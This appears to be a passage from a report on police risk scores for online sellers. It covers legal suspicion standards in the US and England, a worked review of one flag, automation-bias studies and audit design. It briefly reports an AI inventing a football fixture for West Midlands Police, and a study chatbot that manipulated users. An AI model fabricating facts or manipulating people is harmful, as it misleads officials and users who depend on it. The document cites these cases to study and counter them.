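A risk score lacks most of what made the callers in these cases believable. It is not an eyewitness account of Reed taking a bicycle. The software may have calculated it months after the listings appeared, whereas the woman in California called within minutes. Even a correct prediction would be weaker evidence than it was in White's case. If the software correctly predicted that Reed would list another bicycle on Friday, that would show only that he has regular habits, which honest sellers also have.

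A grudge against Reed also can't motivate the software, though someone with a grudge could create a fake account in his name. Unlike an anonymous caller, a scoring system can build a measurable record. In *White*, the court recalled an earlier case in which police acted on an unverified tip from a known informant who had given them information before. A system that investigators had tested on hundreds of similar cases would resemble that informant, while an untested system is closer to the anonymous caller, even if the police know the vendor's name and address.

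American courts have not set a percentage for reasonable suspicion. Scalia guessed in his dissent that 0.1% of careless driving is due to drunkenness, and wrote that the majority would need a basis for believing the proportion was far higher, "say 1 in 10 or at least 1 in 20". In the invented example of a million sellers, 1 in 23 flagged sellers was guilty, so the flag would fall just short of even his lower figure. Raising the system's threshold brought the share to about 1 in 6. Because Scalia's figures come from a dissent, they have no legal force, but they are a rare indication of where one justice thought suspicion might begin.

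### Could more data make suspicion easier?

An officer who cannot rely on the score might try to build suspicion from the data behind it. Ferguson's central worry in *Big data and predictive reasonable suspicion* is that this could become very easy. In most American cases on reasonable suspicion, the officer doesn't know who the person is and has to explain what was suspicious about the person's actions. Face recognition and linked databases let an officer identify a stranger within seconds and then look for reasons to suspect him.

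Ferguson illustrates this with a modern version of *Terry v. Ohio*, the 1968 case that is the basis for the law of brief stops. Detective McFadden watched John Terry pace outside a shop with two other men. In the modern version, McFadden looks Terry up and learns that he has convictions, is addicted to drugs and associates with a gangster who has been charged with several murders. Ferguson thinks these facts might not justify a stop by themselves, but that together with the pacing they would make suspicion easier to establish and probably more reliable. Licence plate data that connected a man to earlier robberies nearby might well be enough to justify a stop. If he were outside an expensive jeweller's, a bankruptcy or the recent purchase of a ski mask could also count against him.

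More data can also clear someone. In Ferguson's example, cameras and plate readers might show that the man spent the morning running ordinary errands. But Ferguson warns that the reasonable suspicion standard may become "practically irrelevant", and he lists bad data, false positives and a shift in power among the drawbacks.

One reply is that most of these facts describe who a person is rather than what he is doing. Terry's convictions would be the same on a day when he was only buying milk. A stop requires reason to suspect a crime, and a fact that is true every day gives police no more reason to suspect someone on one day than on another. If such facts were enough, police could stop the same people repeatedly, much as deputies in Pasco County kept returning to the same homes.

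An officer who picks a suspect first and then searches dozens of databases will usually find something odd. Pollanen's calculation about people who match 15 of 1,000 attributes shows how easily coincidences can look like proof. A judge could correct for this by asking what else the officer searched for and whether any of the results pointed towards innocence. Scalia treated the five minutes of good driving as evidence of innocence.

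Some legal scholars go further and argue that no statistical likelihood, however high, can satisfy the requirement of individual suspicion, but Rich would let a judge consider the score along with everything else. Their disagreement would matter in the invented pool of 1,000 sellers, where about 69% of flagged sellers were guilty. A judge who cared only about accuracy might regard that as a fair probability, while one who wanted facts about Reed's own conduct would still ask what connects him with the stolen bicycle.

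In *What Big Data Means for the Fourth Amendment*, Joh (2015) reviewed the work of Ferguson and Rich and noted that programs that alert police to suspicious people were not yet part of ordinary policing. Fresno was already testing Beware by then, and the operators and patrol officers there had no court ruling on how much legal weight a red rating carried.

### What public posts lose and keep

Police generally don't need a warrant to read publicly available information. Ferguson explains that, under the Supreme Court's older decisions, the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect what people knowingly show the public and gives little protection to records they give to a bank or a phone company. Statutes restrict access to some financial, medical and communications records, but police can get around some of these restrictions by buying data from commercial brokers.

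In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court made an exception for phone companies' location records. The FBI had obtained 12,898 location points from Timothy Carpenter's phone companies, covering about four months, to show that he had been near a series of robberies. It had a court order but no warrant based on probable cause. The majority held that the FBI needed a warrant because the records gave such a complete picture of his movements.

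Joh (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Policing*, finds a broader principle in that decision, pointing out that the majority was concerned about the kind of policing as well as the kind of data. The tracking was cheap and automatic, and it did what no team of detectives could have done by hand. The same is true of software that reads a million people's posts. But the majority called its decision narrow and said it did not disturb the older rules on company records or question ordinary tools such as security cameras. Justice Kennedy, who dissented, saw little difference between phone location records and other business records.

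Reed's listings would be hard to protect under *Carpenter*, since he published them for strangers to read. He would have a better, though still uncertain, argument against a file that combined ten years of posts, including deleted ones, with location data the police had bought. In May 2026, one slide in Ferguson's *Your Data Will Be Used Against You* (2026) summed up the position as "Currently Not Much Private in Public".

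People who post publicly do not thereby consent to a search, and their private messages have more protection than their public posts. The First Amendment also protects lawful opinions, so a police force could not justify punishing its critics on the grounds that their posts were public.

### When the officer has another reason

Police don't need a score to justify a stop if they see the driver break a traffic law. Scalia noted that the officers in California could have stopped the truck if they had seen a single violation. He cited *Whren v. United States* (1996), in which the court held that a traffic violation justifies a stop even if the officer wants to investigate something else.

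That rule helps explain how the Border Patrol units could have local police stop drivers whom analysts had selected from financial data. If Olson's licence plate was obstructed, the officer had a legal ground for the stop, and a court would not have needed to consider whether the financial analysis was sound. The rule does not allow officers to search the car or hold the driver for as long as they like. But nearly every driver eventually commits a minor violation, so an unreliable score can lead to a legal stop.

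### Shared files and the defence

The federal regulation 28 CFR Part 23 limits what police may put into criminal intelligence systems that serve several agencies and receive money under a federal crime control law. An agency may enter a person into such a system only if it has reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in a definable crime, and the information must be relevant to that crime. Information about political, religious or social views must also relate directly to the crime.

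If the score alone does not amount to reasonable suspicion, it cannot justify the entry either. An analyst who wanted to share a file on Reed would first have to find evidence such as the frame number. But the regulation does not cover every police database, and a vendor's collection of a million sellers may not be a criminal intelligence system. The regulation therefore restricts how agencies share suspicions more than it restricts scoring.

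The defence may need to see a score even if the prosecution never mentions it at trial. Since *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors have had to disclose evidence that favours the defendant and is material to guilt or punishment. If the software gave Reed 72 and another seller 95 for the same theft, Reed's lawyer could use the higher score to argue that police ignored a more likely suspect. Test results showing a high error rate could also help the defence if the prosecution relied on the score, as prosecutors wanted to do with Cybercheck.

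The duty is weaker when a score only led police to the evidence. A prosecutor could reasonably argue that a matching frame number proves Reed's guilt, whatever led detectives to Reed. But the match does not show whether police had enough suspicion to search the garage where they found the bicycle. To challenge the search, the defence has to know what the officers knew beforehand, including the score. If nobody recorded the score, even a prosecutor who wants to comply may not know it exists.

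### Rules for federal agencies

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, regulates how federal agencies use AI. For high-impact systems, it requires testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, training, human oversight and a way for people to seek review of decisions that affect them. Agencies had one year to comply and were supposed to stop using noncompliant systems.

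The memorandum allows considerable exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or seriously obstruct critical operations. The memorandum also exempts some limited pilots and does not apply to national security systems. The deadline mattered because tools could go into use before such checks were complete, as CBP's NexisXplore did.

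These rules concern how an agency manages its software. They do not bind city or state police or change how much suspicion an officer needs to make a stop. States and cities can set stricter limits for their own police.

### Reasonable grounds in England and Wales

In England and Wales, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE) requires an officer to have reasonable grounds for suspicion before searching someone in the street for stolen goods. Code A, the official code of practice on these searches, explains what "reasonable grounds for suspicion" means. Scotland has its own legislation and code.

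The officer must actually suspect that the search will find the item, and the suspicion must be reasonable in the light of facts, information or intelligence. A score could count as intelligence, but Reed's 72 indicates how likely he is to sell stolen bicycles, and the officer needs a reason to think he has stolen property with him at that moment. A flag from March would be very weak evidence of what is in his bag in June.

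Code A also bars an officer from searching someone because of their race, age or known previous convictions, unless police have a description of a suspect. An officer may never rely on a stereotype about a group. An officer who relies on a score can rely on these reasons without noticing. If an old conviction had added 30 points to Reed's score, an officer who cited only the total would still be relying on the conviction.

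As an exception, a senior officer who expects serious violence in an area can authorize searches there for a limited time without suspicion about the individual. A score could then influence whom officers search, and they would not have to defend it as reasonable grounds. Equality law would still apply to their choices.

### Looking at someone's accounts again and again

A British officer can usually look at a public profile once without special permission. Returning to it repeatedly to build up a picture of the person's life can require authorization as "directed surveillance" under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, even though anyone can open the page. This can apply if the surveillance is covert, part of a specific investigation and likely to reveal private information. Scotland has a separate act with similar rules.

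An officer who checks one of Reed's listings against a theft report is unlikely to need authorization, but probably does need it to then read his posts every morning for three weeks to find out whom he meets. Software makes it easy to go from a single check to monitoring that needs authorization, because one click can set a watch list to repeat the check every few minutes. An officer who uses a false identity to befriend Reed online may need the separate authorization for undercover sources.

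### Automated decisions after the 2025 Act

Britain kept a rule like Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrites it. The new rule generally permits software alone to make significant decisions, with safeguards, but keeps tighter limits on decisions involving sensitive data such as ethnicity, health or political opinions. The safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it and obtain human intervention. Police can set aside some of these safeguards if, for example, they would obstruct an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision.

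Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful has to consider how far the decision depended on profiling. The Act contains no detailed test, though ministers can make regulations about what qualifies. An officer who looks at Reed's listings, finds a receipt and closes the case clearly has meaningful involvement, but an officer of any job title who confirms 200 flags in an hour probably does not.

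The Act takes effect in stages, by separate regulations. Which rule applies to a decision therefore depends on its date.

Most stops will fall outside these rules anyway, because an officer decides whether to carry them out. The rules matter more when software acts on its own, for instance by putting Reed on a list that triggers an alert whenever a camera reads his number plate. Avon and Somerset says its scores only support an officer's judgement, but the scores would fall outside the rules only if officers really exercise that judgement.

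### Police.AI

The British government wants more AI in policing, and its policing White Paper of January 2026 commits it to developing Police.AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026), a March briefing from the law firm CMS, describes Police.AI as a national framework for consistent and ethically governed use. A White Paper sets out policy but does not change the law. Police.AI could improve testing across the country, but it would not lower the level of suspicion an officer needs, and a ban like the EU's would require legislation.

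Two episodes in the same briefing show what such a framework would have to deal with. West Midlands Police used AI while preparing the case for banning Maccabi Tel Aviv's fans from a football match against Aston Villa. The AI invented an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, and the force at first denied using AI for this. A wrong risk score is much harder to catch than this mistake, which anyone could have found by checking a list of fixtures.

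In the other episode, reported in February 2026, London's Metropolitan Police was testing software that checks its own officers' sickness absence, overtime and similar records for possible misconduct. The Police Federation, which represents officers, called it "automated suspicion". CMS reports that critics fear the system is opaque and could mistake an illness or a heavy workload for wrongdoing. Reed could object to his score for the same reasons.

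### What each decision needs

The table gives the usual requirements and leaves out special powers, such as those for emergencies, borders and terrorism.

| Decision | United States | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Look further | No suspicion needed to read public posts. Phone location records like Carpenter's need a warrant, and an entry in a shared file under Part 23 needs reasonable suspicion. | No suspicion needed for a first look at public posts. Repeated covert viewing may need authorization. |
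| Approach | No suspicion needed for a conversation the person is free to leave. A stop needs specific facts that point to a crime, or a traffic violation. | No suspicion needed for a voluntary conversation. Holding someone for a search needs the same grounds as the search. |
| Search | A search for evidence needs consent or probable cause, and for a home usually a warrant as well. A pat-down for weapons needs a lawful stop and reason to think the person is armed and dangerous. | A street search needs reasonable grounds to suspect that the person has the item. A home usually needs consent, a warrant or a power linked to an arrest. |
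| Arrest | Probable cause to believe that the person committed an offence. | Reasonable grounds to suspect an offence, and reasonable grounds to believe that the arrest is necessary. |

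## What should an officer do when a high score arrives?

The law sets the minimum grounds an officer needs for a stop, a search or an arrest, but it leaves open how to examine a flag. In a hypothetical case, an officer receives a flag on a man called Martin Cole, whom the software scored 92 out of 100 because he listed fourteen bicycles in two months, all below the usual price, and posted photographs of tools. The example assumes that the police may lawfully use the system, which would often be untrue in the European Union.

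The order of the review matters because what the officer learns early can affect how she interprets the rest. Experiments support parts of the order described here, and the other parts are based on reasoning. None of the experiments tested officers reviewing a score based on sale listings.

### What the score measures

Before she opens Cole's file, the officer reads the system's documentation, which she has to do only once for each version of the software. She needs to know what the score measures and on whom the vendor tested it. The vendor says the score estimates whether a seller handles stolen goods, and that it was tested on 2,000 sellers whom police were already investigating. The system flagged Cole in a sweep of every seller in the region, where people who handle stolen goods are much rarer, so the vendor's error rates don't apply to him. She treats the flag only as a reason to read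 his listings.

An officer who skips this step may never learn how often the scores are wrong. In Catalonia, officials use a system called RisCanvi to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites reports that only 18% of prisoners rated high risk went on to reoffend, and that officials disagreed with the system 3.2% of the time. The rate of disagreement presumably covers low ratings too, so it does not prove that officials accepted most of the wrong high ones. But the system does not show officials the 18% figure, so they had less reason to doubt a high rating.

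### Reading the listings before seeing the number

If the system allows it, the officer hides the score of 92, reads Cole's listings and writes down a provisional judgement. She still knows that the software flagged him, because only flagged sellers reach her. Mixing some unflagged sellers into her queue would remove that clue as well.

Agudo and colleagues compared judging a case before and after seeing an AI's advice. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants from witness statements. A supposed AI system gave advice on three cases, and its advice on the last one was wrong. In that case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the advice reached the verdict that the statements supported, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it.

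The advantage disappeared once the first group saw the advice too. When they had to confirm or change the system's assessment, only 43.2% gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2%. Of the 74 people in the first group, only 10 adopted the system's wrong verdict, while 32 settled on a medium probability of guilt. In a second experiment with 260 people and clearer evidence, judging first again led to better initial judgements but no better final decisions.

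A police officer who retreated to "medium" in the same way might keep a file open on an honest seller. The officer in Cole's case therefore keeps her first note and changes it only if she can name a fact she missed. Agudo and colleagues suggest a stronger safeguard, in which a person decides, the software gives a second opinion, and someone else settles any disagreement.

Experts may have the opposite problem. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine 40 X-rays of dogs with help from an AI system. Eight had to make a diagnosis before seeing the system's, and they then changed their minds in only about 5% of the cases where they disagreed with it. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, these eight were right more often than their colleagues when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%), but less often when it was right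 (94% against 96%). The differences are small and the group was tiny, but they suggest that judging first makes people somewhat less likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. That helps when most flags are wrong.

A score can also change how similar two faces seem. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 people a picture of a criminal and three similar-looking people who were presumably innocent, each with a random confidence score. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the face with a score of 98 an average of 4.21 for similarity to the criminal, and the face with a score of 84 an average of 3.20. The scores did not affect whom they identified as the criminal, but random background information did. Participants most often picked the person described as having committed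 similar crimes.

The officer should therefore leave Cole's criminal record closed at this stage too. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a research review, describes a method in which investigators first form their own impression, then receive other information in an order based on how biasing, objective and relevant it is. For Cole, a sensible order would be the listings, the theft reports, the score and then any convictions. If the officer plans to visit him, she should check for a history of violence beforehand. According to the review, it is unclear how to apply the method at real crime scenes. Similarly, *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a fingerprint service that is considering hiding match scores and shuffling the candidate list, but wants more research.

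A risk label doesn't always influence people. In *Justice at Risk?*, De Beuf, van Es and colleagues (2025) gave 679 students and potential jurors an assault case in which the defendant denied the attack. Telling them that his risk of reoffending was high or low did not change how often they found him guilty or how they rated the evidence, but those told it was low found his denial more credible. Hiding the number may therefore also protect an officer from a falsely reassuring score.

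### Whose account it is and what the posts show

The software linked the account to Cole through a phone number, which may have belonged to someone else when the account was opened. The officer looks for a second connection that doesn't depend on the number, such as a public profile where Cole advertises the same bicycles. This step is justified by reasoning rather than empirical evidence, because if the account isn't Cole's, anything she learns from it would be wrongly held against him. She starts with public information because a request to the marketplace would reveal police interest in one of its customers. Until she finds a second connection, she writes "the account holder" in her notes, so that a mistaken match doesn't put Cole's name in a police file.

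She then opens the original posts instead of relying on the software's summary. Three of the fourteen listings are reposts of bicycles that had not sold, so Cole has offered only eleven. Several descriptions mention a bent wheel or a missing saddle, which explains part of the low price. The object that the software labelled "cutting tool" in one photograph is a cable cutter, which mechanics use to trim brake cables, and it lies next to a stand for straightening wheels.

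None of this shows where Cole got the bicycles, but it removes some of the grounds for his high score. The evidence that officers should read the originals is indirect and comes from the studies of Allegheny County's child-welfare workers and of tweets from Chicago.

### The best innocent explanation

The officer now writes down that Cole may buy damaged bicycles, repair them and sell them. She lists the evidence she would expect to find if this were true, such as posts asking for broken bicycles, pictures of the same frame before and after repair, or reviews from repair customers. She also lists what would count against it, such as bicycles that appear within days of local thefts or filed-off frame numbers, and then looks for both kinds of evidence.

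Thinking of an alternative may do little to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* (Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which people who had to explain why their theory might be wrong showed less of this bias, while people who only came up with other theories did not.

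Lenz and colleagues gave 293 current and future German police officers a real Dutch case in which a court had convicted an innocent man of murder. The officers first analysed the case, then received evidence that the man could hardly have reached the scene in time. Some had to list how this evidence contradicted their analysis, and others how it supported it. The instruction made no difference to how guilty they thought he was, and every group's average rating was between 42 and 45 out of 100.

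However, the officers who looked for contradictions proposed more next steps that would test their theory, such as asking the man's colleagues whether he had left work straight after clocking out. This result is less certain, because it disappeared when the researchers excluded officers who had not followed the instructions. Officers with ties to the criminal investigation office rated the innocent man's guilt about nine points higher than the others did, so experience did not protect them from misjudging him. Writing down an innocent explanation may help an officer choose better checks, but she can't rely on it to change her mind before she has done them.

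The warning should also be short. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. A well-timed warning reduced how often they followed its manipulative suggestions from 71.7% to 53.7%. When the warning also required a written reply, the researchers could not detect any benefit, though with only 30 people in each group they could have missed a small one. Two lines telling the officer what to check are still probably more useful than a required written reply.

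### Checking the frame numbers

So far, the officer has mostly used material from the same accounts that the software scored, so she still needs corroboration. Two of Cole's photographs each show an upside-down bicycle with a legible frame number, and she compares both numbers with theft reports. She also looks for stolen bicycles of the same model and colour, but a match would be much weaker evidence because many people own the same model.

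These checks disturb nobody. If no frame number were legible, the officer could ask the marketplace or theft victims for more information, but cheap bicycles and a cable cutter would not justify searching Cole's home. The general rule is to choose the least intrusive action that could settle the question and that the facts already support. It rests on the reasoning that a wrong flag does less harm if it leads to a database check than if it leads to a visit.

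### If a frame number matches

In the first ending, one number belongs to a bicycle that a student reported stolen five weeks earlier. The officer rechecks the digits and asks the student for a receipt or an old photograph, because a typing error could have caused the match. The student's photograph shows the same scratch on the frame as Cole's listing.

The officer now has strong evidence that the bicycle is stolen, but weaker evidence that Cole stole it or knew it was stolen. Someone who repairs bicycles may well buy a stolen one in good faith. If a conversation is likely to settle the matter, she visits Cole and asks where he got it. He might show her messages from the person who sold it to him, and she would then investigate that person.

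A visit could also warn a thief, who might hide the other bicycles. If the officer has specific reasons to expect this, a search may be the least intrusive action that would work, provided the evidence meets the legal standard. Her warrant application should mention the flag as well as the match, so that the judge, unlike the one in Randal Reid's case, knows how the police found the suspect.

The officer records her reasons for agreeing with the flag as carefully as she would record a disagreement. If officers have to explain themselves only when they reject a score, accepting it becomes the easier choice. Lenz and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants judging a defendant's guilt paid more attention to evidence of innocence if they had to explain their reasoning or look for reasons why they might be wrong, although their view of his guilt did not change. The officer's note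 should therefore give the frame number, the theft report and the scratch, and also mention the signs that Cole repairs bicycles. A note reading only "High score, suspicious listings" would not let anyone check her decision.

### If he repairs and resells bicycles

In the second ending, neither frame number matches a theft report. Cole's older posts ask neighbours for broken bicycles, his photographs show frames before and after repair, and several customers thank him for fixing their brakes. The officer had listed these signs before she looked, so she isn't inventing an excuse for him afterwards. Nothing connects Cole with a theft, though the signs don't prove that he acquired all eleven bicycles honestly.

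She closes the file without visiting him. She notes that he appears to repair and resell bicycles, that two frame numbers produced no match, and that the software counted three listings twice and misread a photograph. The developers can use the two software errors to correct the system.

She then deletes the copied posts and the score unless the law requires the police to keep them, for example because of a complaint or a court case. If the score stayed on file, an officer who found the 92 a year later might not see the note that explains it.

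Deletion can cause repeated work, because the system may flag Cole again when he lists more bicycles. To prevent that, the police would have to keep a record of him, which deletion is supposed to avoid. A reasonable compromise is to keep only the account name, the date and the word "cleared" for a few months, with the exact period depending on how often the system rescans the same sellers. The police can also add one wrong flag to an anonymous count, so they can still measure the system's precision. These recommendations rest on reasoning.

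### Time, delay and missed thieves

Suppose the review takes 45 minutes, including ten for a first reading of the listings. In the example of a million sellers, one officer would need about four and a half years to review all 10,445 flags. If the first reading cleared 80% of the flagged honest sellers and 10% of the flagged thieves, 2,404 files would need the other 35 minutes, and the work would take about 1.8 years.

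That saving lets 45 of the 450 flagged thieves go. If the frame number check then finds a match for 80% of the remaining thieves, 324 are left, so the review misses 126 thieves the software had correctly flagged. But the number of honest sellers still under suspicion falls from 9,995 to between 8 and 40, using the two false match rates from the earlier example. In practice, the review would probably miss more thieves because many listings don't show a frame number.

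A thief may sell the bicycle while the officer is checking. She can limit the harm from this delay by saving a copy of the listing as soon as she finds a possible match.

Experiments also show that people reject good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI system in 30.5% of trials, rejecting correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in only 9.7%. Such overrides are a serious problem when the system is usually right. But in the sweep of a million sellers, about 22 flags are wrong for every correct one, so even an officer who rejected flags at random would discard far more wrong flags than correct ones.

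Procedures that make people think first have a similar drawback, because they also make people rely less on correct advice, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were just shown its suggestion with an explanation followed it in 64% of answers. Designs that encouraged people to think for themselves reduced this to 48%, but they did not improve overall accuracy, which included questions where the AI was right.

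People who worked without the AI did best on the questions it got wrong, identifying the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% under the more demanding designs. An officer who sees a wrong flag may therefore judge less accurately than if she had never seen it, even with extra review steps.

### When a post suggests that a life is in danger

An officer may not have time for the full review if a public post appears to threaten someone's life. Suppose Cole had written that he would take a gun to his former employer's warehouse the next morning. The officer can act on those words. Cole's score of 92 for handling stolen goods is irrelevant to whether he will shoot anyone, and a score of 5 would not be a reason to ignore him. Even a score for violence would add little if the software had calculated it from the same post.

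She shortens the review instead of skipping it. She reads the surrounding conversation, since the post may quote a film or a song, and checks whether the account is really Cole's. Someone with a grudge could write a threat in his name to send armed police to his door. Meanwhile, a colleague can warn the warehouse. If the post gives a specific time and place, she should not wait for corroboration that may arrive too late. Emergency powers may allow police to do more than usual, but police must base their grounds for acting on the post and other facts about the danger. A vague remark that "somebody will pay" leaves more time for the normal review.

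The police also have to decide whom to send. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which participants read about men in a mental health crisis and chose between sending medical help and sending the police. Medical staff may be in danger if the man is violent, but sending police to someone who isn't violent can put him at risk. The researchers randomly varied the men's race and religion because people often stereotype Black and Muslim men as violent. An officer can likewise ask whether she would respond the same way if someone of a different race or religion had written the post.

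She gives the responding officers the exact words of the post and what she knows about the account. She leaves out the score of 92 because it could make them more fearful without adding any information about the threat. Once the danger has passed, she completes the record, including whether the threat was real.

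## What must a police force do to make the officer's review effective?

The officer who reviewed Martin Cole's flag had documentation to read, 45 minutes for the file and the freedom to close it. She could not have arranged any of this herself. She would probably have missed more of the system's mistakes if it had been untested or if she had been given five minutes per flag.

### Before buying the system

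The force first needs to write down which offence the score concerns and which decision it may influence, such as which listings to compare with reports of stolen bicycles. Otherwise nobody can tell when officers start using the score for something else, as Chicago detectives apparently did with a list of possible victims.

The force then tests the software on its own past cases, drawn from the kind of pool the force plans to search. The software may use only data from before each investigation, because a later news report of an arrest would reveal the answer.

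The results must show false positives separately for each group. Suppose the software flags 10 of 1,000 cleared sellers from one district and 30 of 1,000 from another. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, so the force should find the cause before going further. With only 100 cleared sellers from each district, the same rates would mean one flag against three, which could easily be chance. A small test that finds no difference between groups is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

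The force also has to compare the system with ordinary police work, because a system can pass an accuracy test and still be a poor use of detectives' time. It could have one team follow up the system's flags and another spend the same number of hours on theft reports, then count how many thieves each team identifies and how many innocent people each investigates.

Finally, the force publishes the results and its reasons for buying or rejecting the system, so that outsiders can object before officers depend on the scores. Green would also require public approval. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, says in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that an organization should not deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes.

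In the example of a million sellers, reviewers would have to reject more than 95% of the flags, so the system seems to fail that test. A police force could reply that a flag does no harm until someone acts on it. That is reasonable if an officer only reads a public listing, but not if the flag also puts the seller on a watch list.

### What the contract must secure

A police force has the most influence over a vendor before signing the contract. Most of the terms below address failures that have already happened, but nobody has tested how well these terms work.

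| Contract term | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The force and outside experts may test the system on cases they choose and publish the results | Dependence on the vendor's own accuracy figure |
| The vendor keeps every version of the software, with its variables and their weights | Scores that nobody can recalculate, as in Bristol |
| The vendor announces changes in advance, and the force tests the new version | Officers relying on error rates from an older version |
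| A defence expert may examine the version that scored the defendant | Trials in which only the prosecution can check the score |
| The force owns the logs and may leave without penalty if the system fails a test | Continued use because leaving would cost too much |

Secrecy clauses can defeat the first of these terms. In 2020, the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that the Royal Statistical Society had offered to help review the algorithm but encountered non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

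Vendors may object that competitors could copy their method, or that thieves could learn to evade it. A court can deal with both concerns by letting the defence expert examine the software confidentially. If a vendor still refuses to allow this, the force should not buy the system for any purpose that could lead to a prosecution.

### How many flags can the force review?

The lower threshold in the example of a million sellers produced 10,445 flags. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each takes about 5,200 hours. If an analyst has 1,500 hours a year for this work after leave, training and other duties, the force needs about three and a half analysts. The table compares this workload with the one at the higher threshold.

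| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 10,445 | About 1,200 |
| Thieves flagged, out of 500 | 450 (recall 90%) | 200 (recall 40%) |
| Precision | 4.3% | About 17% |
| Review time | About 5,200 hours | About 600 hours |
| Analysts needed for a year | 3.5 | 0.4 |

A force with one analyst cannot use the lower threshold properly. The analyst would either have less than nine minutes for each flag or leave most of them unread. If she gave 30 minutes each to 3,000 flags picked at random, about 129 of them would concern thieves. With the higher threshold, she would review flags on 200 thieves in less than half the time.

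A force needs more than extra staff to justify a lower threshold. Moving from the higher threshold to the lower one adds about 9,245 flags but only 250 thieves. For each additional thief, the force would examine about 36 honest sellers and spend over 18 hours on review, compared with three hours per thief at the higher threshold. It should therefore set a minimum precision and a maximum number of flags, and choose a threshold that meets both.

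With the higher threshold, the system fails to flag 300 of the 500 thieves. The force should state this publicly and tell officers that not being flagged does not clear anyone. Missing that many thieves may be acceptable when the system is looking for stolen bicycles. If it were looking for threats to kill, the force would have a stronger reason to hire more reviewers instead of raising the threshold.

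Reviewers also need the freedom to disagree with the system. Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, and its advisers could formally override the result. But the EDPS reports that they had too much work and too little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, performance targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they processed, and as a result many staff processed notices without a proper review. A police force should never set a target for how many flags its analysts confirm.

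In its checklist, the EDPS recommends capping reviewers' workload for each shift and giving them no other tasks during reviews. It also recommends training them with the system's known failures, because research has found that experiencing failures during training can reduce automation bias.

### What an override rate can show

To check the reviews, the force has to log every flag, along with the software version, the reasons shown on screen, the officer's decision and how the case ended. Many managers would look first at the override rate, the share of flags a reviewer rejects. In this invented example, four reviewers each handle 200 flags.

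| Reviewer | Right flags | Wrong flags | Right flags rejected | Wrong flags rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 190 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5% |
| Ben | 190 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5% |
| Carla | 20 | 180 | 0 | 10 | 5% |
| David | 20 | 180 | 18 | 162 | 90% |

Ana, Ben and Carla rejected flags at the same low rate, but Ana made no mistakes, Ben rejected only correct flags, and Carla accepted 170 wrong ones. David's review did nothing to separate thieves from honest sellers, although his high rejection rate looks like vigilance. He rejected 90% of the correct flags and 90% of the wrong ones.

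As with VioGén, the force can't tell from a low override rate alone whether its officers are reviewing flags well. It needs to know what share of the wrong flags each reviewer rejects and what share of the correct ones, and the override rate gives neither figure.

A force can help make reviews effective by having a second reviewer, who does not know what the first one decided, audit a random sample of accepted and rejected flags. Auditing only the overrides would have cleared Carla, because all ten of hers were correct. The EDPS gives a 10% sample as an example, which at the higher threshold would mean about 120 files and 60 hours of work a year.

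The EDPS warns that such sampling finds mistakes only after the decision and can miss those that affect a small group. A force can reduce both problems by having a second person review every case before a visit or search, and by taking larger samples from groups with few flags.

Two reviewers can still make the same mistake, so the force also needs to test reviewers on cases with known answers. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether they spotted the weapon. The EDPS recommends this method for human oversight generally, but does not report how much it improves detection.

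A police force could test its analysts by planting old, resolved cases with changed names. It should plant correct flags as well as wrong ones, because otherwise an analyst who rejected every flag would get a perfect score. The software must also block any visit, search or database entry based on a planted case.

A few planted cases give only a rough estimate of how well one analyst catches wrong flags. An analyst who catches 16 of 20 has a measured rate of 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be between 56% and 94%. If a whole unit catches 160 of 200, the range is about 74% to 85%. Reviewing those 200 cases takes 100 hours, so the force has to include that time in the workload when it sets the threshold.

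Analysts should also sometimes choose cases without seeing any scores, as the EDPS suggests. This would show whether they are losing the skill they need to recognize a wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues raised this concern about workers who start after a tool is introduced.

### Sharing, expiry and suspension

When a unit sends a score to anyone outside it, it should include the reasons for the score. A detective who receives only "92" cannot see that three of the listings used to calculate it were reposts. The force can set its software to export a score only with the variables behind it, the officer's notes and an expiry date. It should also log every recipient so that it can send them all corrections.

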